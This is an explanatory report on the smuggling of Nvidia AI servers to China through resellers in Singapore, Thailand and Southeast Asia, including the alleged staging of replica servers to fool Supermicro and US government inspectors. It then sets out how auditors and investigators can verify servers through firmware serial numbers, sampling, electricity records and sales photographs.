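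A shipping company may have an innocent reason to buy AI servers, since some logistics companies also buy equipment for clients, who repay them later. Such a company should be able to name its client and produce the contract. If a shipping company says it is buying 70 AI servers for itself, the seller should ask where it plans to run them.

The manufacturers probably did not see these payments. The $176 million went to EarthMade, which was the manufacturers' customer, so they would have expected to receive money from an ordinary American company. EarthMade's own staff and its bank could see that shipping companies were paying. A bank can report a suspicious transfer to the US Treasury, but it may not know what an AI server costs or who is supposed to receive one. To use this warning sign, a manufacturer has to ask its reseller who is paying for the export order and request the bank record.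 The contract probably needs to require the reseller to provide both, because resellers do not like to show suppliers what they charge.

### Singapore's case over false end users

Prosecutors in Singapore charged the defendants with defrauding the suppliers. The charge depends on what the buyers told Dell, Supermicro and Asus, so prosecutors do not have to prove that a server reached China. This helps when the servers can be traced only as far as Malaysia, as was true when the law minister discussed the case in March 2025.

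Police and customs officers arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three of them. CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips* reports that Aaron Woon and Alan Wei allegedly promised not to transfer the servers to anyone except the "authorised ultimate consignee of end users". Both men worked for the Aperia Group, which includes a cloud company. The original charges against them involved about US$250 million, according to CNA's *S$55 million Good Class Bungalow seized* (2026). Prosecutors later added Jenny Lim, the group's chief financial officer, to the case. They alleged that Woon, Wei and Lim falsely named an Aperia company as the end user between November 2023 and February 2025.

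The third man charged in 2025, Li Ming, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. In dealings worth around US$140 million, he allegedly told Supermicro that his company would hold the servers and lease them to others. At EarthMade's price, that sum would buy nearly 500 servers. If they had H100s, they would draw about five megawatts before cooling, and Supermicro could have asked to see the contract for that power.

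The newest charges concern servers that Aperia resold. Prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe on 12 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, which relays local reports, says that two companies where he held senior posts bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. The companies allegedly had reason to believe that Aperia had obtained the servers by deceiving its suppliers. If both companies received the servers in Singapore, each sale was an in-country transfer under US rules.

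The 917 servers were worth a little over US$100 million, or about $109,000 each, which is less than 40% of what EarthMade paid for an H100 server. Some of the 917 may have had weaker accelerators or none, which is consistent with the authorities' statement that the servers "may" have contained Nvidia chips. The number of servers is a poor measure of how much controlled computing power left Singapore.

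The defence has so far said little about the facts. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that Wei and the Aperia companies will contest every charge. Their lawyers asked the authorities to consider "regulatory flux" and the difficulty of complying with several countries' laws. US export rules changed repeatedly in this period, so the argument could matter if the dispute is about whether a sale needed a licence. It helps less with the question of whether Aperia intended to use the servers itself, because a company should know its own plans whatever the rules are. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

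### The Thai order that failed

The largest single order in the four cases never shipped. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company in October 2023, supposedly for a company in Thailand. Six hundred of the servers contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China, and English certified in writing that the servers were not going there. Prosecutors allege that he was working with Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly to supply Chinese buyers.

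English paid the seller more than $20 million in January 2024, about 12% of the price. That month, while discussing an upcoming compliance review, he asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly on the emails. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. It also reminded English that US companies could not sell to businesses headquartered in China. In February, the chip designer tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale did not go through.

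Both companies were looking for the Thai customer itself, and a signed certificate was no substitute. The group had prepared for questions about documents. When Kelly wrote in June 2023 that someone wanted more details about English's company, its customers and its revenue, English replied that he had faked them weeks earlier. A buyer can make up such details, but it is harder to fake a Thai company with staff who expect 750 servers and have somewhere to put them.

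The Daily Signal reports that, according to the criminal complaint, Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off federal law enforcement about the attempted smuggling. These are presumably the chip designer and hardware seller that the Justice Department does not name. Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and the other two surrendered three days later. In May, Gerut reported that Zheng was being held without bail and that prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges.

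The seller's response was good but not perfect. It took a large payment around the time it was raising doubts about the order, though the department does not say whether it kept the money. In April 2024, English tried to order another 500 servers, claiming to represent a second Thai company and signing a statement that it was the end user. That order also failed, for reasons the department does not give. If the seller was already helping investigators, it may have had good reason to keep talking to him. Otherwise, it needed to screen English as well as the company, because the company could have had a clean record while he did not.

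## Inspections after delivery and the Supermicro case

The seller in the Thai case could still refuse the order because it had not shipped the servers. After delivery, a seller with doubts needs someone to check the servers in person. The manufacturer can audit its customer, or the US government can do a post-shipment verification, in which an official visits to confirm that exported goods are at the location listed in the paperwork.

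US prosecutors say a Supermicro customer passed an audit in August 2025 with warehouses full of non-working replica servers. That December, it allegedly showed some of the same replicas to a US official.

### Who goes, and what they can demand

A manufacturer usually sends its own compliance staff to inspect a customer's servers, though it can hire a local auditor. The inspectors compare the servers they find with a list of those the manufacturer shipped. The manufacturer has no legal right to enter a customer's building, so the visit depends on a clause in the contract or on the customer's wish to keep buying. In practice, the two sides agree on a date, and the customer decides who shows the inspectors around.

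To check goods after delivery, BIS posts export control officers at US embassies and consulates and sends agents from the United States on short trips. They compare the goods with the export papers, ask how the company uses the goods, and may record serial numbers. US officials have no legal power to enter premises abroad, so BIS normally arranges the visit with the company and, in many countries, with the host government. The amount of notice varies by country, but the company usually knows about the visit in advance.

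| | Manufacturer's audit | Post-shipment verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes | Compliance staff or a hired auditor | A BIS officer or visiting agents |
| Right to enter | The contract, or the customer's goodwill | Consent of the company, and often of the host government |
| What they compare the goods with | The order and the factory's serial numbers | The export declaration, any licence and the end-user statement |
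| Usual notice | Enough to agree a date | Varies by country |
| If the customer refuses or fails | The manufacturer can stop supplying it and tell BIS | BIS can restrict exports to it and open an investigation |

BIS can put companies that refuse inspections on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for American exporters to supply them.

In 2024 BIS had roughly a dozen export control officers to do these inspections worldwide, one of whom covered most of Southeast Asia from Singapore. Congress has since increased the agency's budget, so there may be more now. BIS makes more than a thousand checks a year, but these cover every kind of controlled export, including machine tools and aircraft parts, so a buyer of AI servers could reasonably expect never to meet an officer.

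A manufacturer has more staff in the region and better records of what it shipped. But it earns money from the customer it inspects, and the people who know that customer best are often the manufacturer's own sales staff.

### What Company-1 bought

On 19 March 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw co-founded Supermicro and was a director and its senior vice president for business development. Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office (he is not the Nvidia manager surnamed Chang in the Flying Tiger case). Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant, as it noted that day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges and Chang has not answered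 them in court, so the accusations against both remain unproven.

The customer was a Southeast Asian business that the indictment calls "Company-1". According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed Company-1's executives to order servers as if for the company's own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan. The servers then went to Company-1 elsewhere in the region, and a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. Repacking would also have left Company-1 with a supply of genuine Supermicro boxes.

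Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure covers all its purchases, though news reports often give it as the value of the servers diverted to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They give no exact total for the diverted servers but say the defendants conspired to divert billions of dollars' worth.

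Gerut reports in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (2026) that Company-1 was Supermicro's eleventh-largest customer in the fiscal year to June 2024, with purchases of $99.7 million. That leaves at least $2.4 billion for the following 18 months, or about $133 million a month, which is more than Company-1 spent in that whole fiscal year.

The number of servers depends on the price. EarthMade paid $282,000 for each of its servers in January 2024, and Supermicro's price in the Thai case was similar, since CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes an order for 232 servers at $61,788,560, or about $266,000 each. Those are prices for older models. Company-1 also bought servers with B200s, which cost closer to $500,000. With 10.2 kilowatts for an H100 server and 14 for a B200 server, the two prices give a range:

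| | All H100 servers at $282,000 | All B200 servers at $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Company-1 bought ($2.5 billion) | 8,900 servers, 90 megawatts | 5,000 servers, 70 megawatts |
| Diverted in late April to mid-May 2025 ($510 million) | 1,800 servers, 18 megawatts | 1,020 servers, 14 megawatts |

The power figures leave out cooling, which would add 20% to 50%. They are probably somewhat high, because some of the money may have bought servers without accelerators. Even so, Company-1's equipment should have been drawing seven to nine times the 10 megawatts at which BIS advises sellers to look more closely at a data centre. A site or group of sites that size takes a year or more to build and needs a large grid connection, so the local electricity company would have known about it.

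An FBI official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* put the number of diverted servers in the hundreds. That count is hard to reconcile with the $510 million from those few weeks alone, since even 999 servers would have to cost more than $510,000 each to reach that total.

### The messages about the deadline

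The reason for the spring rush was the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to require a licence for sales to countries like Company-1's from mid-May 2025. According to Gerut, Liaw texted a Company-1 executive that January: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A few days later, Liaw offered to ship 512 B200s by February. If he was counting GPUs, that is 64 servers, worth about $32 million.

Honest customers were in a hurry too, and a sales executive might well have sent these two messages to any of them. Other messages are harder to explain as ordinary sales work. In March 2025, Company-1's executive sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw allegedly reassured him and kept asking about orders. In August, a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of further arrests, and Liaw replied with a row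 of sobbing emojis.

A jury could read those exchanges as showing knowledge of a crime, or as worry about a trade that was attracting attention. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants, Company-1 and the brokers discussed in other messages where in China to send the servers, and those messages are likely to be the prosecution's strongest evidence. If Liaw took part, they are difficult to read as innocent.

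### How the shipments got past the compliance team

As Company-1's purchases increased, Supermicro's compliance team began audits and put holds on shipments, which stopped orders until someone cleared them, according to NonProArchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the holds, and that they and Company-1's executives supplied false documents naming Company-1 as the end user.

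The compliance team was suspicious enough to stop shipments, but if the allegations are true, it could not keep blocking them when a director and a general manager wanted them to go ahead. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) called the scheme "pretty sophisticated" and said that the compliance function had apparently not detected it, which seems only half right.

In the Thai case, by contrast, Supermicro put the order on hold after Nvidia's staff raised suspicions, and refunded the part payment, according to CRN, which inferred the names of both companies from context. The charges don't mention any ally of that buyer on Supermicro's board. How well a hold works therefore depends on who can lift it. The safest rule is to let only compliance staff lift a hold, after they record the evidence that changed their minds, and to have independent directors settle the dispute if a director objects.

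Supermicro's chief compliance officer in fiscal 2025 was also its chief financial officer. The day after the court unsealed the charges, the company separated the two jobs by making DeAnna Luna, its head of trade compliance, acting chief compliance officer.

Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data-centre capacity for its purchases. Flying Tiger had used a price quotation for the same purpose. A false lease is more convincing than a quotation, but few data centres in Southeast Asia have tens of megawatts to rent, so a compliance officer could have called most of the possible landlords in a day or two.

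The compliance team began an audit in late 2024, possibly because Nvidia was asking Supermicro and Dell at about that time to check on their customers in the region. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Supermicro employee, to do the inspection, and worked with Company-1's executives to manage access to the sites. Supermicro could have prevented this by requiring its compliance department to choose the auditor without consulting the sales office responsible for the account.

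Another review that year missed the alleged scheme. As Gerut reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026), a Supermicro director led an investigation after the company's accountants, EY, resigned. She reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls or knew of any diversion. The 11 may not have included Company-1's orders. If they did, a document review would have been unlikely to reveal the diversion, because the documents named Company-1 as the end user and only a site visit would have shown otherwise.

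### The August 2025 audit

Supermicro planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025. To prepare, Sun allegedly planned for about 100 workers, along with forklift operators, meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. They set out replicas in Supermicro boxes at warehouses that Company-1 rented.

An operation like that requires advance notice. It is also cheap compared with the value of what it protects. Even at $400 a day each, 100 workers would cost $280,000 for a week, about the price of one H100 server.

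According to the indictment, as reported by Scannell in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, Sun took photographs and videos of the replicas for a Supermicro compliance auditor who was "off-site enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. The replicas may not have needed to be very good, because they only had to look right in pictures where Sun chose what to show.

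Sun then told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!", and orders resumed within days. On its own, the reply is consistent with Liaw believing the audit was genuine.

The U.S. Attorney's Office says there were thousands of replicas, while Gerut wrote in a March article that there were hundreds. "Thousands" is about right if nearly all of the 2,107 units counted were replicas. If there were only hundreds, the rest of the count must have been real servers or boxes that nobody opened.

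The number of servers alone should have worried Supermicro. If each of the 2,107 units was an eight-GPU server, together they were worth between $594 million and $1.05 billion. At an interest rate of 8%, leaving that much equipment in boxes costs $0.9 million to $1.6 million a week, and the servers also lose value. A company that rents out computing power earns nothing from a boxed server. Company-1 might have been waiting for a building to open, as often happens, but then it had little reason to order more.

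The boxes were also inconsistent with Company-1's supposed leases of data-centre capacity for its purchases. Given those leases, the auditor should have expected to find most of the older servers installed. Running 2,107 servers takes 21 to 29 megawatts and a lot of cabling, and produces a lot of noise and heat. Supermicro could have asked which data centre the servers would be installed in and when, then refused further orders until the first few hundred were running.

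Simple changes would have made this audit much harder to fake. Supermicro could have sent two people from different departments and barred both from accepting hospitality from the customer. If only one could enter the warehouse, the other could have watched on a live video call and asked to see particular boxes. Supermicro could also have asked why Sun, a broker, was supplying evidence about goods that Company-1 was supposed to own and use.

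### The visit in December

In December 2025, BIS sent an officer to check Company-1's purchases. At a warehouse, Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the replicas from August. They unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, stuck these on the replicas and boxes, and repacked everything. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

During the inspection, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions. The officer could have asked for identification and called the firm. According to the indictment, as reported by The Indian Express, Sun made false statements about servers that were supposedly in storage but had already gone to China.

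The reason they had to move the labels is not public. The officer may have asked to see particular serial numbers, and the replicas from August may have carried different ones. If so, giving the company the numbers in advance was a mistake. An inspector can agree on a date and a building with the company without sharing the list of serial numbers until arriving.

The second inspection also had the advantage of coming four months later. A construction delay might explain why servers were still boxed in August, but many of them should have been running by December. If BIS had had Supermicro's audit report, the officer could have asked what had happened to those 2,107 units. When a manufacturer and BIS compare their findings, they can notice that a customer's stock never leaves the warehouse.

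The staging may not have fooled the officer. Prosecutors describe it only as an attempt to pass the inspection, and they filed the indictment on 17 March 2026, about three months after the inspection. BIS may already have been suspicious when it arranged the visit. Prosecutors could also bring charges over the false answers, and Sun's guilty plea in October included conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the three counts in the March indictment.

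### Telling a working server from a replica

A serial-number sticker identifies only the object it is stuck to. The factory also stores serial numbers in the server's firmware, the software built into its chips, where a hair dryer cannot reach them. The auditor can check them as follows:

1. Choose a serial number from the manufacturer's shipping list and ask the customer to produce that server.
2. Open the case and look for the eight accelerators under their large heat sinks.
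3. Plug the server in. A small separate computer on the main board, called the management controller, starts as soon as it has power.
4. Connect a laptop to the controller and read the serial numbers of the main board and chassis.
5. Switch the whole server on and read the serial numbers of the eight GPUs.
6. Compare all of them with the manufacturer's record of the parts it installed.

An empty replica fails at the second step. A more careful one, with a cheap computer inside, might reach the fourth, but it would not have eight GPUs to list. The auditor should bring the laptop, because the customer can control what their own screen shows. Remote attestation, in which the GPU proves its identity cryptographically, is a stronger check.

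The test doesn't need a data centre, because an idle eight-GPU server draws perhaps two or three kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle, and most warehouses can supply that. Running all eight GPUs at full load is better evidence, because a meter on the power cable will show whether the machine is working, but it takes 10 to 14 kilowatts. If the servers are already installed, the auditor can do this without unpacking anything.

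Testing every server would take too long, but an auditor can test a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the servers are replicas and the auditor tests *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one replica is approximately

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

For a 95% chance, the auditor needs the following samples:

| Share of servers that are replicas | Servers to test |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
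| 5% | 59 |

Running 29 tests at 15 minutes each would take a little over seven hours. Reading the stickers on all 2,107 boxes at two minutes each would take 70 hours and prove much less. If nearly everything in the August warehouses was a replica, plugging in one machine would have been enough to reveal the substitution.

The sample has to come from the manufacturer's shipping list, because a buyer can keep a few real servers at the front of the warehouse. The customer should also have to produce each server within an hour or so, because with more time it could fetch one from somewhere else. Sampling is less likely to detect small diversions. If 5% of 2,107 servers were missing, they would be worth $30 million to $53 million, and a sample of 29 would have about a one-in-four chance of including none of them.

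An auditor can use electricity bills to test a claim that the servers are in use. Running 2,107 servers at 70% of their maximum power would use 11 to 15 million kilowatt-hours a month, not counting cooling. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $1.1 million to $1.5 million. A warehouse with lights and a few forklifts might spend a few thousand dollars a month. The auditor should get the bill from the electricity company or the data centre's owner, with the customer's permission. In a shared data centre, the bill has to cover only the customer's own racks, because other tenants may be using the power.

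A low bill proves nothing about servers that the customer says are in storage. The auditor can instead ask the warehouse's owner for its entry and exit records and recent camera footage. A warehouse that received 2,107 real servers and sent most of them out again should have a record of the trucks. The footage from December shows how useful such recordings can be, though the visit was already part of a federal investigation or soon would be.

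Unannounced visits would have spoiled the preparations in both August and December. They are difficult to arrange because a data centre's guards will not admit a stranger, and a customer can reasonably say that it has other tenants' privacy to protect. A contract that allows inspection on 24 hours' notice is a workable compromise, because it would leave very little time for preparations such as finding 100 workers and a bus.

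A surprise visit does not help if the replicas are permanently in place, though, so the auditor still has to switch on some of the servers. A server that passes every test can also be smuggled out the next day, so the manufacturer needs to repeat the visits at irregular intervals for as long as the servers are valuable enough to smuggle. That would be too expensive for most customers, but a customer spending $133 million a month could easily have justified an auditor's time every few weeks.

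### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The four counts were conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods from the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice. Tom's Hardware reported in April that he had pleaded not guilty. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* gives his sentencing date as 8 September 2027.

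Sun's plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not establish what Liaw knew. A jury will have to decide that from the evidence at Liaw's trial. Sun's sentencing is set for about six months after that trial is due to start, which would be consistent with an agreement to testify, but the reports of his plea do not mention one.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is free on a $5 million bond. He faces three conspiracy counts, the most serious of which carries up to 20 years in prison. Judge Edgardo Ramos first set the trial for 2 November 2026. In June, Liaw's lawyer said that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena for documents about the defendants, and argued that the documents could help the defence. The court then moved the trial to March 2027,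 as Gerut reported in August. Chang had not appeared in court by 10 October 2026.

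## What packaging, labels and photographs show

Diverted servers usually leave the factory with the usual labels, and sellers in China photograph the servers to attract buyers. If a serial number is legible, an investigator may be able to work out which company built the server, who first bought it and where it is now. The builder is usually easy to identify, but the first buyer's name is in private business records. The present location is the hardest to prove, because a server can move the day after someone photographs it.

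### Labels from the carton to the GPU

The carrier's label on the outside of the carton has an air waybill number, the destination airport and sometimes the consignee's name. The airline or freight forwarder keeps the waybill, which names the party that received the goods on that leg. After several flights, an older label may remain under the newest one.

The manufacturer's carton label usually gives a model or part number, a serial number, an order number and the country of origin. The order number on one carton can help trace the manufacturer's customer and every other server in the order. Papers attached to the carton may repeat the serial number. Oracle's *Locating the Chassis Serial Number* mentions a yellow information sheet that does so on the packaging of one of its ordinary servers.

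The position of the serial number on a server depends on the maker. Supermicro puts it at the rear, beside the sockets, and puts a separate chassis number on the side, near the sliding rail. According to ASUS's *How to find Serial Number (SN) of Your device or BIOS version*, the number is on the side of the chassis or the top of its cover. The sticker on a Supermicro motherboard also names the country where the company made the board, which may not be where it assembled or sold the server.

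Dell gives each server a Service Tag, a short code that serves as its serial number. According to Dell's *Locate Your Server's Service Tag*, the code is on a pull-out tab, usually at the front, and on the left side of the chassis. Anyone who enters it on Dell's support site can see the server's warranty status and support history. Dell's *Locating the Express Service Code and Service Tag* describes a rear label on some models that gives the date of manufacture. That date can matter for older machines, because companies could lawfully sell servers with A100s to China until the United States restricted them in 2022. A photograph of one in China is evidence of diversion only if the server was built after the restriction.

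Dell may not know who owns a server, because it doesn't always receive the customer's details. It lists several cases in which this happens, such as when a distributor leaves the end user out of its sales report. Dell also asks owners to report second-hand purchases and permanent moves to another country, but lawful owners can easily forget and a smuggler has no reason to comply. To register a second-hand server, however, the new owner has to supply the previous owner's details. If someone in Shanghai asks for help with a server still registered to a company in Kuala Lumpur, Dell has a good reason to ask questions.

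The GPUs have their own labels. NVIDIA (2023) shows a sticker with a serial number and bar code near the bracket of an H100 card. The GPUs in an eight-GPU server are much harder to reach. On one model, a technician has to release ten screws, pull out the GPU tray and lift off two covers to get to an H100's heat sink, according to Dell's repair instructions. A photograph of a closed server therefore doesn't show the GPU labels.

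| Label | Record it leads to | Who holds the record | What the record may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier's label | Air waybill | Airline or freight forwarder | Where the carton went next |
| Manufacturer's carton label | Sales order and packing list | Manufacturer | Whether the server is still in the carton |
| Chassis label | Assembly record, warranty and any registered owner | Manufacturer | Later owners who did not register |
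| Motherboard sticker | List of parts in each server | Manufacturer | Whether a repairer has since moved the board |
| GPU label | Nvidia's sale, then the manufacturer's list of parts | Nvidia and the manufacturer | The end user |

Distributors and resellers may also record serial numbers when goods pass through their warehouses, which can take the search beyond the manufacturer's own customer.

The labels on a single server can disagree for innocent reasons. ServeTheHome's *Supermicro SYS-821GE-TNHR 8x NVIDIA H200 GPU Air Cooled AI Server*, a hardware review, explains that a technician can swap the tray holding the processors and leave the chassis in the rack. The GPUs are in a separate removable tray. A genuine chassis in Malaysia therefore doesn't guarantee that the original GPUs, which account for most of the server's price, are still inside.

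### What the model number adds

A model number narrows down which GPUs a server could contain. Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer SYS-821GE-TNHR* covers servers with either H100s or H200s, so a carton with that number could hold either. Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer SYS-822GS-NBRT User's Manual* lists only the B200. This difference matters when a photograph shows a server in China in 2026, because a Chinese company might have imported H200s under a US licence, but the US government has not allowed sales of B200s to China.

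The two models also look different from behind, which helps identify them if the seller has cropped out the label. The rear of the older one has seven exhaust fans, a dozen expansion slots and 3,000-watt power supplies, according to Supermicro's *SuperServer SYS-821GE-TNHR User's Manual*. The rear of the B200 model has 12 fans and six 6,600-watt power supplies, and its expansion slots are at the front.

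The size of a sealed carton can help show what is inside. Supermicro (2024) gives the packaged size of the SYS-821GE-TNHR as 698 × 750 × 1,300 mm, so a carton no higher than a person's knee probably does not contain that server.

### Working from a sales photograph

Suppose in June 2026 someone on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, posts a picture of three cartons in a warehouse. The caption advertises eight-GPU B200 servers in stock in Shenzhen. One carton is open, showing the back of a server. The label on it has Supermicro's logo, the model number SYS-822GS-NBRT and a serial number.

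The open server has 12 fans and six power supplies where Supermicro's manual shows them, so Supermicro very probably built it. But the server may not have come in that carton, and the two closed cartons could be empty. To connect the serial number to the server, an investigator needs a photograph of the same number on the chassis and confirmation from Supermicro that it made a server with that number.

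Supermicro's records should then link the serial number to the first buyer. The order might, for example, have come from a distributor in Singapore that named a data centre in Malaysia as the end user. Supermicro would be unlikely to show a customer's order to a journalist, but US investigators can demand it with a subpoena. Investigators also have to read the number correctly. Dell warns customers that the letter B can look like an 8 and O like a zero. If two characters in a blurred picture could each be a B or an 8, there are four possible serial numbers, which may belong to four different customers.

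The distributor may have done nothing wrong, so the investigator also has to follow the invoices from one buyer to the next.

The caption is weak evidence of the server's location, because a seller may claim to have stock that it only hopes to get. If the picture includes a fire-hose cabinet with simplified Chinese characters and the telephone number 119, the two together point to mainland China. Singapore and Malaysia also use simplified characters, and Taiwan and Japan also use 119, but none of them uses both. To establish that the picture was taken in Shenzhen, the investigator has to identify the building, from other pictures of it or by going there. The date of the picture matters too, because the server may have moved since.

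If every step in this reasoning is correct, someone took a B200 server to China without a licence. The picture does not show who. The distributor, a reseller or the data centre could have sold the server on, or a thief could have stolen it on the way.

Small doubts add up over a chain like this. Suppose the investigator is 90% sure of each of five things: the picture is recent, the server belongs to the label, the serial number is right, the sales records are complete and the warehouse is in China. If the doubts are independent of each other, the chance that all five are true is

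$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

That is too low to justify accusing anyone, but easily high enough to justify asking the Malaysian data centre to show the server. If the data centre can do so, the label in the photograph was a copy or the investigator misread it. Otherwise, the data centre has to explain where the server went.

### Testing the picture

The best starting point for examining a photograph is the original file, because a phone normally stores the time and the phone's model with each picture, and often the coordinates. Social networks and messaging apps usually remove this information, so the investigator should ask whoever took the picture for the original. The information is easy to edit, so it should only support other evidence.

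A reverse image search looks for earlier copies of a picture. Reviews such as ServeTheHome's contain detailed photographs of AI servers, which a seller with no stock could copy. Finding no earlier copy is weak evidence that a picture is original, because search engines cover Chinese social networks poorly, and cropping or mirroring a picture can hide the match.

Sellers also reuse each other's pictures. If five brokers each advertise the same ten servers, someone adding up the servers advertised will count 50. Matching scratches, torn tape and carton arrangements can show that two pictures are of the same goods.

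A monitor in a photograph may display a date, a company's name or a list of GPUs, though serial numbers read directly from the hardware are much better evidence than a photograph of a screen. Windows, columns and floor markings may match those in a landlord's advertisements, which would help identify the building. A contract from the same month for the same model and quantity supports the photograph more strongly than a second one from the same seller, who could have faked both photographs.

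The investigator can also choose a word and ask for a new picture with that word handwritten next to the serial number. This rules out an old photograph and shows that the seller has access to a label. Software can now alter a picture convincingly, so it is safer to hold a live video call and tell the seller where to point the camera.

Even an honest American broker has good reason to blur a server's label in a photograph, so a blurred label is not a sign of guilt. The tag on the front of the SYS-821GE-TNHR includes a password for the server's management controller, and Dell tells customers never to post a Service Tag publicly. A Chinese seller has a further reason to hide the number, since it could expose the supplier.

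### Servers in a data centre

A photograph of an installed server leaves less doubt than cartons do, since a server with cables attached and lights on is less likely to be an empty case. But its appearance doesn't prove that it is real. Prosecutors allege that Sun, the broker in the Supermicro case, photographed replicas for an auditor.

The rack's mounting holes also show how tall a server is, because they follow a standard unit, or U, of 44.45 mm. Supermicro's H100 server is 8U tall, while the manual for the ESC N8-E11, an eight-GPU server from ASUS, describes a 7U chassis. Counting holes can therefore help to tell the makers apart when a door or a cable covers the logo.

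Serial numbers are harder to photograph once the server is in a rack. The rails and neighbouring servers hide the side and top, where ASUS puts its labels. Supermicro's rear label may still be legible behind the cables. Dell's label is the most accessible, because it is on a tab that anyone standing in front of the server can pull out.

A photograph of servers installed in a data centre is useful mainly because it can lead to the user instead of the seller. Data-centre operators publish photographs of their halls, and an investigator may be able to match the floor, ceiling and cable trays to those in the picture. The operator should know which customer rents those racks, and its electricity records should show whether the servers are running.

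Many data halls look alike, so a photograph alone may not show which one it depicts. A seller could present a lawful installation in Malaysia as its own work in China to impress customers. To identify the hall, an investigator needs a feature specific to the building or confirmation from someone who has been inside.

### The Financial Times investigation

The best-known investigation to use such pictures appeared in the Financial Times on 24 July 2025. The newspaper reported that at least $1 billion in advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). In April the Trump administration had restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for Chinese customers.

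PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth* lists the evidence as dozens of sales contracts, company filings and accounts from several people with direct knowledge of the deals. Distributors in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces were selling B200s, H100s and H200s, and the B200 was the easiest to find. One distributor compared the trade to a seafood market and said there was "no shortage". Some distributors offered to test the servers to show that they would work as soon as the buyer plugged them in.

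Sellers advertised openly on Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, they could do so because China does not ban trade in these chips as long as the seller has paid the taxes. Some were already advertising the B300, which was not yet on the market, so an advertisement does not prove that the seller has the goods.

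The newspaper also obtained pictures of packaging and installations showing the logos of Supermicro, Dell and Asus. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* mentions boxes with Supermicro and Asus logos in social media advertisements. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* adds that the newspaper traced the B200 servers of one of the largest sellers to Supermicro but found no evidence that Supermicro was involved in smuggling them.

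That seller was Gate of the Era, a company in Anhui founded in February 2025. Notebookcheck reports that it obtained at least two bulk shipments of B200 servers. The company and its affiliates sold nearly $400 million worth from mid-May onwards.

Most reports call the product a "rack" and give its price as $489,000. It contained eight B200s, was about the size of a large suitcase and weighed roughly 150 kg, according to Fudzilla, so it was a single server. The reported price was the top of a range of 3 million to 3.5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $490,000), down from more than 4 million yuan in mid-May. A fall of at least an eighth in two months is consistent with plentiful supply, but demand may also have weakened, since Nvidia announced in July that it expected to sell the H20 in China again.

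The newspaper put these prices about 50% above those in the United States, which implies an American price of

$$\frac{\$420{,}000}{1.5} = \$280{,}000 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{\$489{,}000}{1.5} = \$326{,}000$$

This is well below the roughly $500,000 that the previous section used for a B200 server. A smuggler who paid that much and sold for $489,000 would have lost money. Large buyers may have negotiated much lower prices, or the newspaper may have compared the servers with a cheaper configuration. If $326,000 is closer to the truth, the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say went to China in the spring of 2025 would be about 1,560 B200 machines, not 1,020.

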